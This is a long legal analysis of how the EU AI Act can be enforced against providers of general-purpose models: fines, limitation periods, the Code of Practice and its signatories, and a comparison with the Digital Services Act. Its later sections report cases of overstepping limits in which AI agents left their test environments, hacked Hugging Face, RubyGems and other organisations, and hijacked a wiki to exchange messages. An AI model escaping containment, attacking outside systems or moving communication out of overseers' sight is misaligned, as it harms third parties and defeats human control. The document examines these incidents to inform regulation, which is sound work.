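EU courts usually decide only whether a Commission decision is lawful. Article 101 gives them "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can also replace the Commission's amount with their own. They can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and competition law provides examples of each:

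- In 2022 the General Court cancelled a €1.06 billion fine that Intel had received in 2009.
- In the same year it reduced Google's fine over the Android operating system from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion.
- In 2007 it raised a fine on the chemicals company BASF from €34.97 million to €35.02 million.

Judges so rarely increase fines that the risk would hardly deter a provider from going to court. The Intel case is a better guide to what a provider could gain and how long it may take. It is uncertain how closely the judges would examine technical evidence. They often leave the Commission some discretion over complex assessments, but they would probably want to know how the Office ran its tests, whether others could repeat them, and whether the model behaved the same way outside the test.

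### How long the Commission has

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. The five-year period restarts with each investigative step, such as a request for information, a request for access to a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings. The Commission can therefore gain years of extra time by sending an invitation to a dialogue, which takes very little effort.

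However often the limitation period restarts, the power to fine expires after ten years, which is twice that period, plus any time the Commission's decision is before the EU courts.

For example, a provider might release a model in October 2026 without a training summary and publish the summary on 31 March 2027. The dates below could be off by a day or so because periods start on the next working day.

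| Date | Event | Last day for a fine |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | The breach ends | 31 March 2032 |
| 15 September 2028 | The Commission requests information | 15 September 2033 |
| 1 February 2033 | The Commission opens proceedings | 31 March 2037 |
| 31 March 2035 | The Commission imposes a fine | |
| 31 May 2035 | The provider challenges it in court | Suspended |
| 31 May 2038 | The court annuls the fine for a procedural error | 31 March 2040 |

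Opening proceedings in February 2033 would give the Commission until February 2038 to impose a fine, but the outer limit, ten years after the breach ended, falls earlier. The three years in court extend that limit to March 2040. The Commission therefore has 22 months to correct its error and fine the provider again for the missing summary, up to 13 years after the breach ended.

Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it. Each attempt to collect it restarts the five years, and the regulation sets no limit on the total time.

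Such long periods help a regulator with few staff, which may have to put a case aside during an emergency. They are less suitable for AI models, because after ten years the provider may no longer have the hardware to run the model. The AI Office and the provider should therefore keep full records of an evaluation, including the exact version of the model, for much longer than the model is on sale.

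### Periodic penalty payments

No provision gives the Commission the power to impose "periodic penalty payments", meaning daily penalties, on a model provider. The limitation rules refer to them several times, and Article 101 mentions them once, in its sentence on setting the amount. The phrase looks like a leftover from competition law or the Digital Services Act.

The Commission could not rely on these stray references. In *Könecke*, a 1984 case about agricultural aid, the Court of Justice held that a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis, which an implementing regulation cannot supply.

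The lack of daily penalties weakens the Commission most when it needs something quickly. If a provider refuses access to a model, the Commission can fine it, but only after issuing preliminary findings and letting the provider reply. The fine does not grow if the refusal continues. The Commission could probably fine the provider again, but would have to repeat the procedure. A daily penalty of 5% of average daily turnover, the maximum in competition law, would cost Alphabet about $55 million a day. For any company, it would reach 3% of annual turnover after 219 days.

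### Does the ceiling deter the largest firms?

For any provider with annual turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine equals about eleven days of revenue. Whether this is a lot depends on how much the provider gains by breaking the rules.

A developer might expect a new model to increase its revenue by 10%, and be able to release it earlier by skipping outside tests. The maximum fine equals about 110 days of that extra revenue. If the developer thinks it has a one-in-four chance of paying the maximum, the expected fine is about 27 days of extra revenue. The Code of Practice suggests 20 working days, or four weeks, for most evaluations. With these invented but plausible numbers, skipping the tests would roughly break even, before counting costs or the value of reaching customers ahead of a competitor. A smaller fine or a lower chance of detection would make skipping them profitable.

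The ceiling on fines should work better for duties that cost little to meet. Few companies would risk hundreds of millions of euros to avoid writing technical documentation. The ceiling is less certain to work for the training summary, because an honest one may help copyright owners sue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. A developer facing a similar claim might risk a fine because it expects a lawsuit to cost more.

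Critics doubt that large companies notice existing fines. City AM's *Billion-dollar regulatory fines fail to dent Big Tech* calculates that Apple could have paid all its 2025 fines with just over three days of free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. It adds that Apple continued similar conduct after a €500 million fine over its App Store. However, this is evidence more about the fines authorities chose than about the maximum they could impose. Alphabet's maximum fine under the AI Act would be $12.1 billion, about two months of its 2025 free cash flow and 9% of its net profit.

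The Commission rarely imposes fines near the legal maximum. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising services, according to BISI's *Digital Sovereignty as De Facto Tariff?*. That was about 1% of Alphabet's revenue for the previous year, where competition law allows up to 10%. A fine at the same fraction of the AI Act's maximum would cost Alphabet about €1.1 billion, or six days of free cash flow. A fine that size would change little unless it came with an order that affected the model.

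American business groups think the fines are already too high. ITIF's *The EU's Fine Regime Is a Costly Policy Problem* (2026) argues that fines based on global turnover fall disproportionately on American technology firms, which earn much of their revenue outside the EU. Alphabet earned 29% of its 2025 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so a ceiling based on its EU revenue would be below $3.5 billion. Such a ceiling is harder to justify because a developer that skips a safety test usually releases the same model worldwide and so benefits from the breach outside Europe too.

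The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also argues, in *Arbitrary and Abusive US Chamber Report on EU Fines of American Companies*, that fines should be directly connected to actual harm. This makes sense for overcharging, where an authority can estimate customers' losses, but it fits the AI Act poorly because the Act's testing and security duties exist to prevent harm. Under the Chamber's approach, a developer could leave a dangerous model unprotected for a year and owe little or no fine if nobody happened to steal it.

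## How signatories of the Code of Practice are treated compared with non-signatories

When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice, which is one of several advantages of signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the AI Act but must find their own way to show that they meet them.

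### What the Code is in law

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, and more than 1,400 participants contributed, according to the European Commission. The chapters on transparency and copyright match the duties of all providers under Article 53, and the chapter on safety and security matches the extra duties in Article 55 for models with systemic risk. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, notes that under Article 56 the AI Office may invite providers to adhere to the Code, but it cannot require them to.

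On 1 August 2025 the Commission found the Code adequate, as did the AI Board in a separate assessment. Providers can therefore rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not prove that they comply. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) contrasts the Code with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at its request. A provider that meets those standards benefits from a "presumption of conformity", so the Commission would have to show that the provider broke the law anyway. The Code is a substitute until such standards exist.

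The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* warns that the Code does not provide legal certainty, while the Commission promises signatories more of it. Both are partly right, because signatories know better than other companies what the Office will look for, but a court could still decide that the Code requires less than the Act.

Article 101 penalises breaches of the Act, so breaking the Code is not an offence in itself. A signatory that ignores a commitment has to demonstrate compliance with the Act in another, harder way. Signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time. The European Commission says the Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version.

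### Who has signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories and, separately, xAI.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
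| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |

Euronews counted about 26 signatories in August 2025, so the list has since shrunk, but it still includes all the large companies Euronews named then. No major Chinese developer has signed.

xAI must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. In July 2025 it posted on X that it supported AI safety, but it called the copyright provisions overreach and other parts of the Code harmful to innovation. Meta refused the whole Code the same month. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

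De Biase (2026) reports in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti fatti* that Meta, which rejected the Code of Practice, accepted a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations have signed that code. It covers the transparency of AI systems, so accepting it does not help Meta show that it meets its duties as a model provider.

### The difference the Commission promised

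In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it would focus its supervision of signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. It promised them "increased trust" because they are open about their measures. It may also reduce a signatory's fine if the signatory has implemented commitments in the Code, but not just for signing it.

The Commission expects a provider that has not signed the Code to report its measures to the Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. It suggests a gap analysis comparing those measures with the Code's. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and model access, because the Office knows less about how they comply. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) predicts fewer audits for signatories, but the Commission has not promised any particular number.

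The guidelines are not binding, so a provider could decline to write a gap analysis. But if it follows neither an adequate code nor a harmonised standard, Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act still require it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the Commission to assess.

Signing the Code may not reduce a provider's paperwork. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists what each group has to submit. Signatories with systemic-risk models send a Safety and Security Framework, describing how they manage those risks, and a Model Report on each model. Non-signatories send a report on how they intend to comply. Both groups must notify the Commission of models with systemic risk and report serious incidents. The paperwork is easier for signatories mainly because they know in advance what the documents should contain.

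### An example: access for outside evaluators

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk using state-of-the-art methods, but does not expressly require them to involve outsiders. A recital mentions "internal or independent external testing". The Code is stricter, requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a new model in addition to their own testing, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search early and find nobody suitable.

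Suppose two developers each release a model with systemic risk. One has signed the Code's safety chapter, while the other has not signed it and uses only its own testers.

| Stage | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Brings in outside evaluators or documents why an exception applies | Documents its internal tests and why they are state of the art |
| Report to the Office | Includes available evaluators' reports and explains its choice of evaluators | Explains its own method, ideally with a gap analysis that admits the lack of outside testing |
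| After release | Gives suitable outside evaluators free access for further study, unless the model is similar to a safe one | Shows how else it finds problems that its own staff missed |

The non-signatory might point out that its testers do not report to the managers who decide on release, and that it publishes its methods so that others can repeat the tests. If the Office found this unconvincing, it could request the raw results and, if those were insufficient, evaluate the model itself. To fine the developer for inadequate testing, the Commission would have to prove a breach of Article 55, not just a departure from the Code.

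A signatory has committed itself to outside testing, so it would find it hard to argue that such testing was unnecessary. A dispute with a signatory would start from narrower questions, such as whether the evaluators were qualified and had enough time and access.

### What ended in August 2026

The Commission promised signatories some leniency for the first year. If they did not implement every commitment immediately after signing, the Office would assume good faith and "not reproach them for violating the AI Act". The Commission was more cautious in its FAQ on signing, writing that the Office would "not necessarily" consider such signatories to have broken their commitments. It gave the cybersecurity measures as an example of work that takes time. These include multi-factor authentication and restrictions on sharing accounts and devices, according to ASIS International.

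The Commission conceded little by making this promise to signatories, because it could not fine any provider before August 2026. Non-signatories could also get help, since the Commission used its guidelines to invite any provider that expected difficulties to contact the Office. The promise would matter mainly if the Commission later tried to fine a company for conduct before August 2026. A signatory, unlike a non-signatory, could then argue that it had relied on a precise assurance from an EU institution.

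The leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission began enforcing full compliance by both groups. A signatory that still had not finished its security programme that September could no longer rely on the promise. It is less clear how the Office would treat a company that signs now. The FAQ sets no deadline for signing and no end date for the Office's patience. However, it justifies that patience by the Code's recent publication, and this reason has weakened with time.

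### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories also have a regular forum with the AI Office, the Signatory Taskforce, which they set up to help them apply the Code consistently. The AI Office chairs the Taskforce, whose rules of procedure and list of members are public.

At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Office discussed how information about models' real-world use and behaviour could help monitor systemic risks after release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The meeting also covered web crawling and how developers respect copyright holders' opt-outs.

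Just over five weeks later, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, which included questions about monitoring after release and copyright. Companies at the July meeting had therefore already had a chance to hear the Office's views on both subjects and raise practical problems. As a non-signatory, Meta could talk to the Office separately but had no part in developing a shared interpretation of the Code. That interpretation could still affect Meta if the Office uses the Code to judge Meta's alternative measures.

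### Did the first requests treat the groups differently?

The August requests provide little evidence that they did. More than 30 companies received them, and the Commission lists only 22 signatories, including xAI, so at least nine recipients had not signed. The Commission has not said how many of the others had.

Virkkunen explained the choice of recipients to Euractiv by citing the companies' conduct, such as gaps on copyright or an existing close dialogue with the Commission. She did not cite signing the code as a reason, but signatories may find such a dialogue easier to maintain, which would give them an indirect advantage.

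In May, Christoph suggested asking every signatory to demonstrate how it was meeting its commitments, which would have given the Office a baseline and exposed gaps early. He also argued that visibly heavier scrutiny of non-signatories would encourage more companies to sign. The Commission has not publicly done either. If Mätzler reads the letters correctly, providers must now either sign the Code or match it in another way.

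Signing the Code has not protected companies from scrutiny after an incident. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 31 July 2026) describes OpenAI's explanation of how its practices match the Code. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, and press reports say it is preparing proceedings against both.

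### Is the Code still voluntary?

Some critics argue that the Code is voluntary only in name. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, an analysis of the policy choices behind it, points out that the Code is part of how the Act is enforced, because the Commission considers a provider's commitments when it sets fines. Non-signatories may also receive more requests. Those that compare their measures with the Code in a gap analysis end up explaining every departure from a text they rejected. The industry group CCIA, quoted in IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025), called the burden on providers disproportionate.

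The Commission replies that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. This is legally correct, but the example of outside evaluators shows why Meta might not be satisfied. The Act leaves it arguable whether a developer needs outside evaluators, and the Code largely settles the question for signatories. If the Office treated every departure from the Code as a defect, it would settle the question for non-signatories too.

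Extra questions for non-signatories are easier to defend, because a regulator that has not received a Model Report has to find out another way how the developer tests its model. The requests must still be necessary, and a provider can challenge a binding one in court, so the Office could not lawfully use them to punish a refusal to sign. A company of Meta's size can also afford to answer them. A small developer has less choice about signing, because adopting a ready-made set of measures is much cheaper than designing and defending its own.

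### Does signing buy lenience?

Other critics think signatories are treated too leniently. Andrews reported for IAPP that when the final Code came out, members of the European Parliament complained that it had become weaker during the negotiations. One of them, Sergey Lagodinsky, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. He objected that the Code excuses providers from disclosing a model's energy consumption if they lack the data, whereas the Act's requirement is binding (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

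The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that the Commission replied that it could decide only whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain that position and address the point about energy, with a first meeting by 20 March 2026.

If Lagodinsky's complaint about the energy data is right, a provider could follow the Code and still break the law. The Commission would find it awkward to fine that provider, because it would have to explain how the provider was negligent in following a text that the Commission itself had declared adequate. On such points, the Code could protect signatories quite well in practice, even without a legal presumption in their favour.

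Signing the Code would protect developers much less if they failed to do what they had promised. A signatory's Framework and Model Report give the Office a detailed account to compare with what happened, so a developer that promised strong isolation of its test environments would struggle to explain how a model escaped. Whether signatories are treated leniently will therefore depend on whether the Office checks their reports or simply files them. In the November open letter that Uuk summarises, the three civil society organisations urge the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet, to ensure full enforcement of the Act and the Code. They want the Commission to follow up its information requests by using its stronger powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

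## The first cases: AI agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, AI agents left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. On 31 July, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing, according to Fortune (2026). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar case on 18 September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies and treated them as part of the exercise. Borak also lists Meta among the companies that had hacking incidents that summer.

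Two earlier OpenAI incidents became public only in September. In the spring, agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. In May, agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. Cornelißen writes that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September and that outside researchers made the RubyGems attack public on 11 September.

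### From talks to formal requests

The Commission began by discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Foo reported on 31 July in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It could not send formal requests for another two days. At about that time, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe had responded to the first such intrusion with silence.

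The companies also volunteered some information. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when OpenAI filed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls the timing "the whole question", because Article 55 requires reports without undue delay and the agents had taken over the wiki months earlier. There was no report about RubyGems, and Soares writes that the Commission has admitted this.

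On 11 September Regnier said it was high time for the providers to "get their house in order". He said the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission declined to say which versions of their models were available in the EU, which could matter a great deal in court. The following week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards, but Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said she would invite the leading developers to discuss the pace of development.

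Henna Virkkunen spoke about the incidents twice in October. In an interview on the 9th, the day she addressed the scientific panel, she said the AI Act "covers the whole life cycle of these models", according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The panel's experts, however, saw leading developers investing in increasingly powerful models with inadequate security and feared that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

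At a summit in Dublin on the 14th, Virkkunen said that hacking and rogue AI undermine trust in the technology, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). She also said the Office had sent information requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Euronews reported that morning that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the incidents.

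### When the Office sent the incident requests

Virkkunen's Dublin speech was probably about the general round of 24 August, since she named no company and the three topics she listed match the safety questions from that round. Some accounts merge that round with the incident requests, and Bot Mutiny presents the speech as the announcement of the incident requests.

The Office sent the incident requests later, in October, according to Stanciuc, who was relaying a Bloomberg report. Euronews had the story by mid-morning on 14 October, so the Office must have sent them in the first two weeks of that month. The scientific panel contributed questions to the requests. If it did so at its meeting on 9 October, the requests went out between then and 14 October, but the Office could have consulted members earlier. It is not publicly known whether either company had also received the August letter.

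According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission asked for more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected EU-based organisations. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had only sent requests and was assessing the answers. By 6 December the Commission had opened no proceedings, so the "investigation" in the October headlines was still an inquiry with no formal charges or findings.

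### What the Act exempts

Article 2 contains two exemptions for research, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research. A company that develops models to sell them could rarely rely on this exemption.

Article 2(8) is much wider. It excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" concerning a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25 confirms that this includes "product-oriented" work, so a developer can invoke the exclusion for a commercial model.

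The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, also helps the companies because it contains a similar exclusion. A model still in testing is arguably not a general-purpose model under the Act. Article 55 would then not apply to it, since that article covers only general-purpose models.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it was not written with agents escaping from tests in mind. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel was more cautious. He told Soares that there is no consensus on whether the Act covers models still in testing, because it is product legislation built around the moment a product reaches the market.

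Article 2(8) has its own exception for testing in real-world conditions, but it does little to help the Commission when an agent escapes. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data and check compliance. An agent that escapes onto a real company's server is in real-world conditions, but its developer was not running that kind of trial.

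### Can an escape count as a release?

A Commission official, speaking anonymously, gave Euronews a different theory. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

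The text of the Act gives this theory little support. A company places a model on the market by supplying it in the course of business, and puts a system into service by supplying it for its intended purpose, but nobody supplied a model or system to Hugging Face. Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service, but the argument seems weaker than that.

The official's wording resembles part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, which mentions a significant impact on the EU market. But that definition describes the harm that providers must guard against and does not determine when their duties begin.

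The comparison with a virus also weakens the Commission's position. A separate EU directive on the contained use of genetically modified microorganisms requires laboratories to assess risks and maintain containment, whether or not they sell a product. The AI Act has no such rules for AI laboratories, and Article 2(8) generally excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is placed on the market or put into service.

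### Duties over the whole life cycle

More broadly, the Commission argues that the duties apply before release. It told Soares that providers must assess and mitigate a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", a position it also took in its 2025 guidelines.

Two of the Act's articles support the view that it applies before a model reaches customers. Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. The duty in Article 52 to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk can arise before training starts. Neither provision would make much sense if the Act applied only once customers had access to the model.

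But Article 2(8) uses the word "any", and guidelines cannot narrow an exemption that the legislators wrote. In April 2025, more than a year before the incidents, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) listed development-phase duties and the limits of the research exemption among the Act's open questions.

One way to give effect to both provisions is to examine the developer's earlier conduct once the model is released. A company that releases a model becomes its provider and must then be able to show that it properly assessed the risks of development. A careless test could therefore become evidence of a breach on the day of release. If the company abandons the model instead, it never becomes a provider and commits no breach. This reading seems better than either extreme, although it prevents the Commission from acting on an escape until the model is released.

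The Commission's statements are hard to reconcile. If the duties apply from the start of pre-training, the Office could enforce them during testing, yet the official told Euronews that it would not. Perhaps the Office has chosen not to intervene in tests unless something goes wrong. That would be a sensible policy for a small office, but a court would still need to know at what point the Office's legal power starts.

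### A model already on sale

Article 2(8) exempts testing only until a model reaches the market, so it does not cover the test if the agents ran on a model already on sale in the EU. Relying on this limit is the Commission's simplest way to apply the Act, because it does not depend on how the Act treats escapes.

The Act may apply even to an unreleased version of a model, because the guidelines would give an internal version the same legal status as released versions from the same pre-training run. The lawyers who told Euronews that the Act does not apply assumed that the models had not yet reached the market. Under the guidelines, that depends on which pre-training run produced the model behind each agent, and the companies have not made this public.

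A company could answer that the guidelines do not bind courts, and that a version with new abilities is a new model whatever its origins. The definition could also help the company, because if the same training run had produced a model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, the guidelines would give every later version until August 2027 to comply. The Commission would struggle to deny that extension while insisting that all the versions are one model.

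### A failed test as evidence of a failed risk assessment

According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument again faces the problem of Article 2(8), which excludes research on AI models before they are placed on the market.

The Commission's case becomes much stronger if it uses the test as evidence about other models that the company already sells. Suppose a developer offers one model to European customers and tests a more capable one in-house. The new model escapes its test environment, and the developer learns that its monitoring misses certain behaviour. If the developer uses the same monitoring for the model on sale, the finding applies to that model too, and Article 55 requires the developer to reassess the risk. The research exemption would not excuse a failure to do so, because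 that model is already on the market.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's known escapes took place before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026, so a fine for the escapes themselves would face a serious objection about retroactivity. A case about what the companies did afterwards would avoid that objection. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that regulators could check whether the two companies are keeping their commitments under the Code of Practice, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

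The companies would probably reply that a test proves little about a product. Developers often remove safeguards to measure a model's most dangerous capabilities, and customers never get that version. This could be a good defence against a claim that the model failed to refuse harmful requests. It would be less convincing if the fault lay in monitoring that the company uses for both tests and products.

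A case over late reporting would be narrower and need simpler evidence. Herbosch argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Commission considers that OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems attack, so it evidently thinks the reporting duty can cover an escape from testing. OpenAI's reports on other incidents do not show that it agrees, since a company may file a report to be safe or because it promised to under the Code.

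### What each side would have to prove

The evidence the Commission needs for a fine depends on the argument it chooses.

| Argument | What the Commission would have to prove | What the company would try to show |
|---|---|---|
| The model was already on sale | The agents ran on a version from a pre-training run already supplied in the EU | The version came from a new run, or was different enough to be a separate model |
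| The duties cover development | The company meant to release the model and had not properly assessed the risk of escape | It had no settled plan to release the model, or its assessment was reasonable at the time |
| The test revealed a risk in products | Models on sale carried the same risk, and the company did not reassess it | The test used settings that customers never get, or the company did reassess |
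| The company reported late or not at all | It knew of a serious incident and delayed | The harm was not serious enough, or it reported as soon as it understood what had happened |

The victims' location matters less under these arguments than under the theory that an escape can trigger the Act. The Commission's question about EU-based organisations suggests that it has not abandoned that theory, or wants to show a risk at EU level. The wiki may be useful here because Cornelißen links it to Graz in Austria.

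Both sides could cite general principles of EU law. Courts tend to interpret exemptions narrowly, which favours the Commission, but they also require a clear legal basis for a penalty, which favours the companies. A dispute among specialists about whether the Act applied would also make negligence harder to prove.

The Commission can ask questions before it settles any of this. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, so they are providers and have to answer requests about their compliance. The Commission could ask which pre-training run an agent came from, since that is plainly relevant to compliance. It could fine a company for a misleading answer alone, and the research exemption would be a poor defence.

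### What a ruling would mean for models used only inside a lab

A developer can use a model for months without selling it, for example to write code or run experiments. Such use is no longer testing in the ordinary sense. Apollo Research argues that the Act can apply as soon as a company deploys an AI system internally, because Article 2(8) exempts only what happens before a system is put into service, and a company can put a system into service for its own use.

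The model in an internal coding agent could count as placed on the market. The European Commission's FAQ says an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

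Putting a system into service for one's own use counts under the AI Act only if the use is in the EU, and most advanced models are used by staff in California. Apollo Research suggests that the Act could still apply if a foreign developer gives employees in the EU the output of a system running abroad. That might cover an American company with engineers in Dublin, but the company could avoid it by cutting off their access. Access by EU staff would be an odd basis for deciding whether safety duties apply to a very capable model.

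If the courts fully accept the companies' reading, a developer could keep its most capable model in-house, and Article 55 would not apply until the model reached the market. Until then, the Office would have no right to test the model, and the developer would have no duty to report an escape. Developers would also have a reason to delay releases in Europe. Other laws on hacking, data protection and liability would still apply, but they mostly deal with harm after it happens.

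Even those may leave gaps. Soares reports Gori's point that the EU's Product Liability Directive lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. The Commission has withdrawn its proposal for an AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law from people including Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act.

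If the Commission won by arguing that internal and released versions of a model share a pre-training run, the Act would cover those internal versions but not models from new runs, which are likely to be the most capable. Winning on the argument that the Act applies to a model's whole life cycle would extend coverage to models from new runs too, at least if the developer intended to release them. The Office could then expect risk assessments and incident reports long before launch. A developer could still dispute this by saying it had no plans to release a model, and the Commission would need internal documents to prove otherwise.

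Even if the Commission won, it would not always have a suitable remedy. It can restrict or recall a model on the EU market, but this achieves nothing if the model was never on that market. Pandit notes that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggests limiting internet access until the provider has fixed the safety problems, which would address the danger more directly. The Commission would have to evaluate the model before ordering this under Article 93, and if the model was unreleased, it would face the argument about Article 2(8) again.

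## What enforcement of the Digital Services Act suggests

The Commission has not yet taken a case against a model provider from opening to decision, but it has taken several cases that far under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which Christoph calls the closest precedent. The DSA makes the Commission the direct supervisor of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. DG CONNECT, the department that contains the AI Office, handles the cases. According to the legal scholar Peers (2026), the supervised companies include Meta, X, Google and LinkedIn from the United States, and TikTok, Temu, Shein and AliExpress from China.

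The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, much as Article 55 of the AI Act requires of developers. OpenAI now has both sets of duties. The Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA on 31 August 2026, with 159.1 million monthly users, according to the European Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*.

### The powers compared

In *Digital Services Act (Questions and Answers)*, reposted by Kurzy.cz, the Commission likens its DSA powers to those it has in antitrust cases. Its powers over model providers are narrower in most respects.

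| Power | DSA, largest platforms | AI Act, model providers |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests | To the platform and others likely to know about a breach (Article 67) | To the provider only (Article 91) |
| Interviews | Yes, with the person's consent (Article 68) | None |
| Inspections | Yes (Article 69) | None |
| Orders to preserve evidence | Yes (Article 72) | None in Articles 91 to 93 |
| Technical access | Databases and algorithms (Articles 69 and 72) | Tests of the model, with access up to source code (Article 92) |
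| Interim measures | Express power (Article 70) | Only in the procedural regulation, and contested |
| Binding commitments | On any suspected breach, with fines for breaking them (Articles 71 and 74) | On systemic risks only, with no separate penalty |
| Periodic penalties | Up to 5% of average daily turnover (Article 76) | None |
| Maximum fine for a breach | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher |
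| Maximum fine for a false answer | 1% | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Removal from the market | Temporary block by a national court, as a last resort (Article 82) | Commission order (Article 93) |

The AI Act is stronger on testing, false answers and removal. Its weaknesses are mostly in getting evidence from an unwilling company and making that company act quickly.

Some of the missing powers may matter less than the table suggests, because the Commission hardly uses them. Its record of DSA cases up to 6 November 2026 shows no inspections or interim measures. The record shows one threat of interim measures, against TikTok, which worked within two days.

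### The case against X

The Commission sent X a request for information on 12 October 2023 and opened proceedings about two months later, on 18 December. It issued preliminary findings after another seven months, on 12 July 2024. It fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, nearly 17 months after the findings, in the first fine under the DSA.

According to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026), X committed three breaches. It sold blue checkmarks in a way that deceived users about who was behind an account, kept a public archive of advertisements that was unreliable and hard to search, and obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that X had 60 working days to explain how it would fix the checkmarks and 90 to deal with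 the other two breaches. The Commission accepted X's corrective measures on 15 July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). This was almost 31 months after the Commission opened proceedings.

X is also asking the General Court to annul the decision. According to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026), the US Justice Department announced on 24 September 2026 that it had applied to support X in court. The Commission replied that it had a solid case and would defend it. A year after the fine, the court had not ruled.

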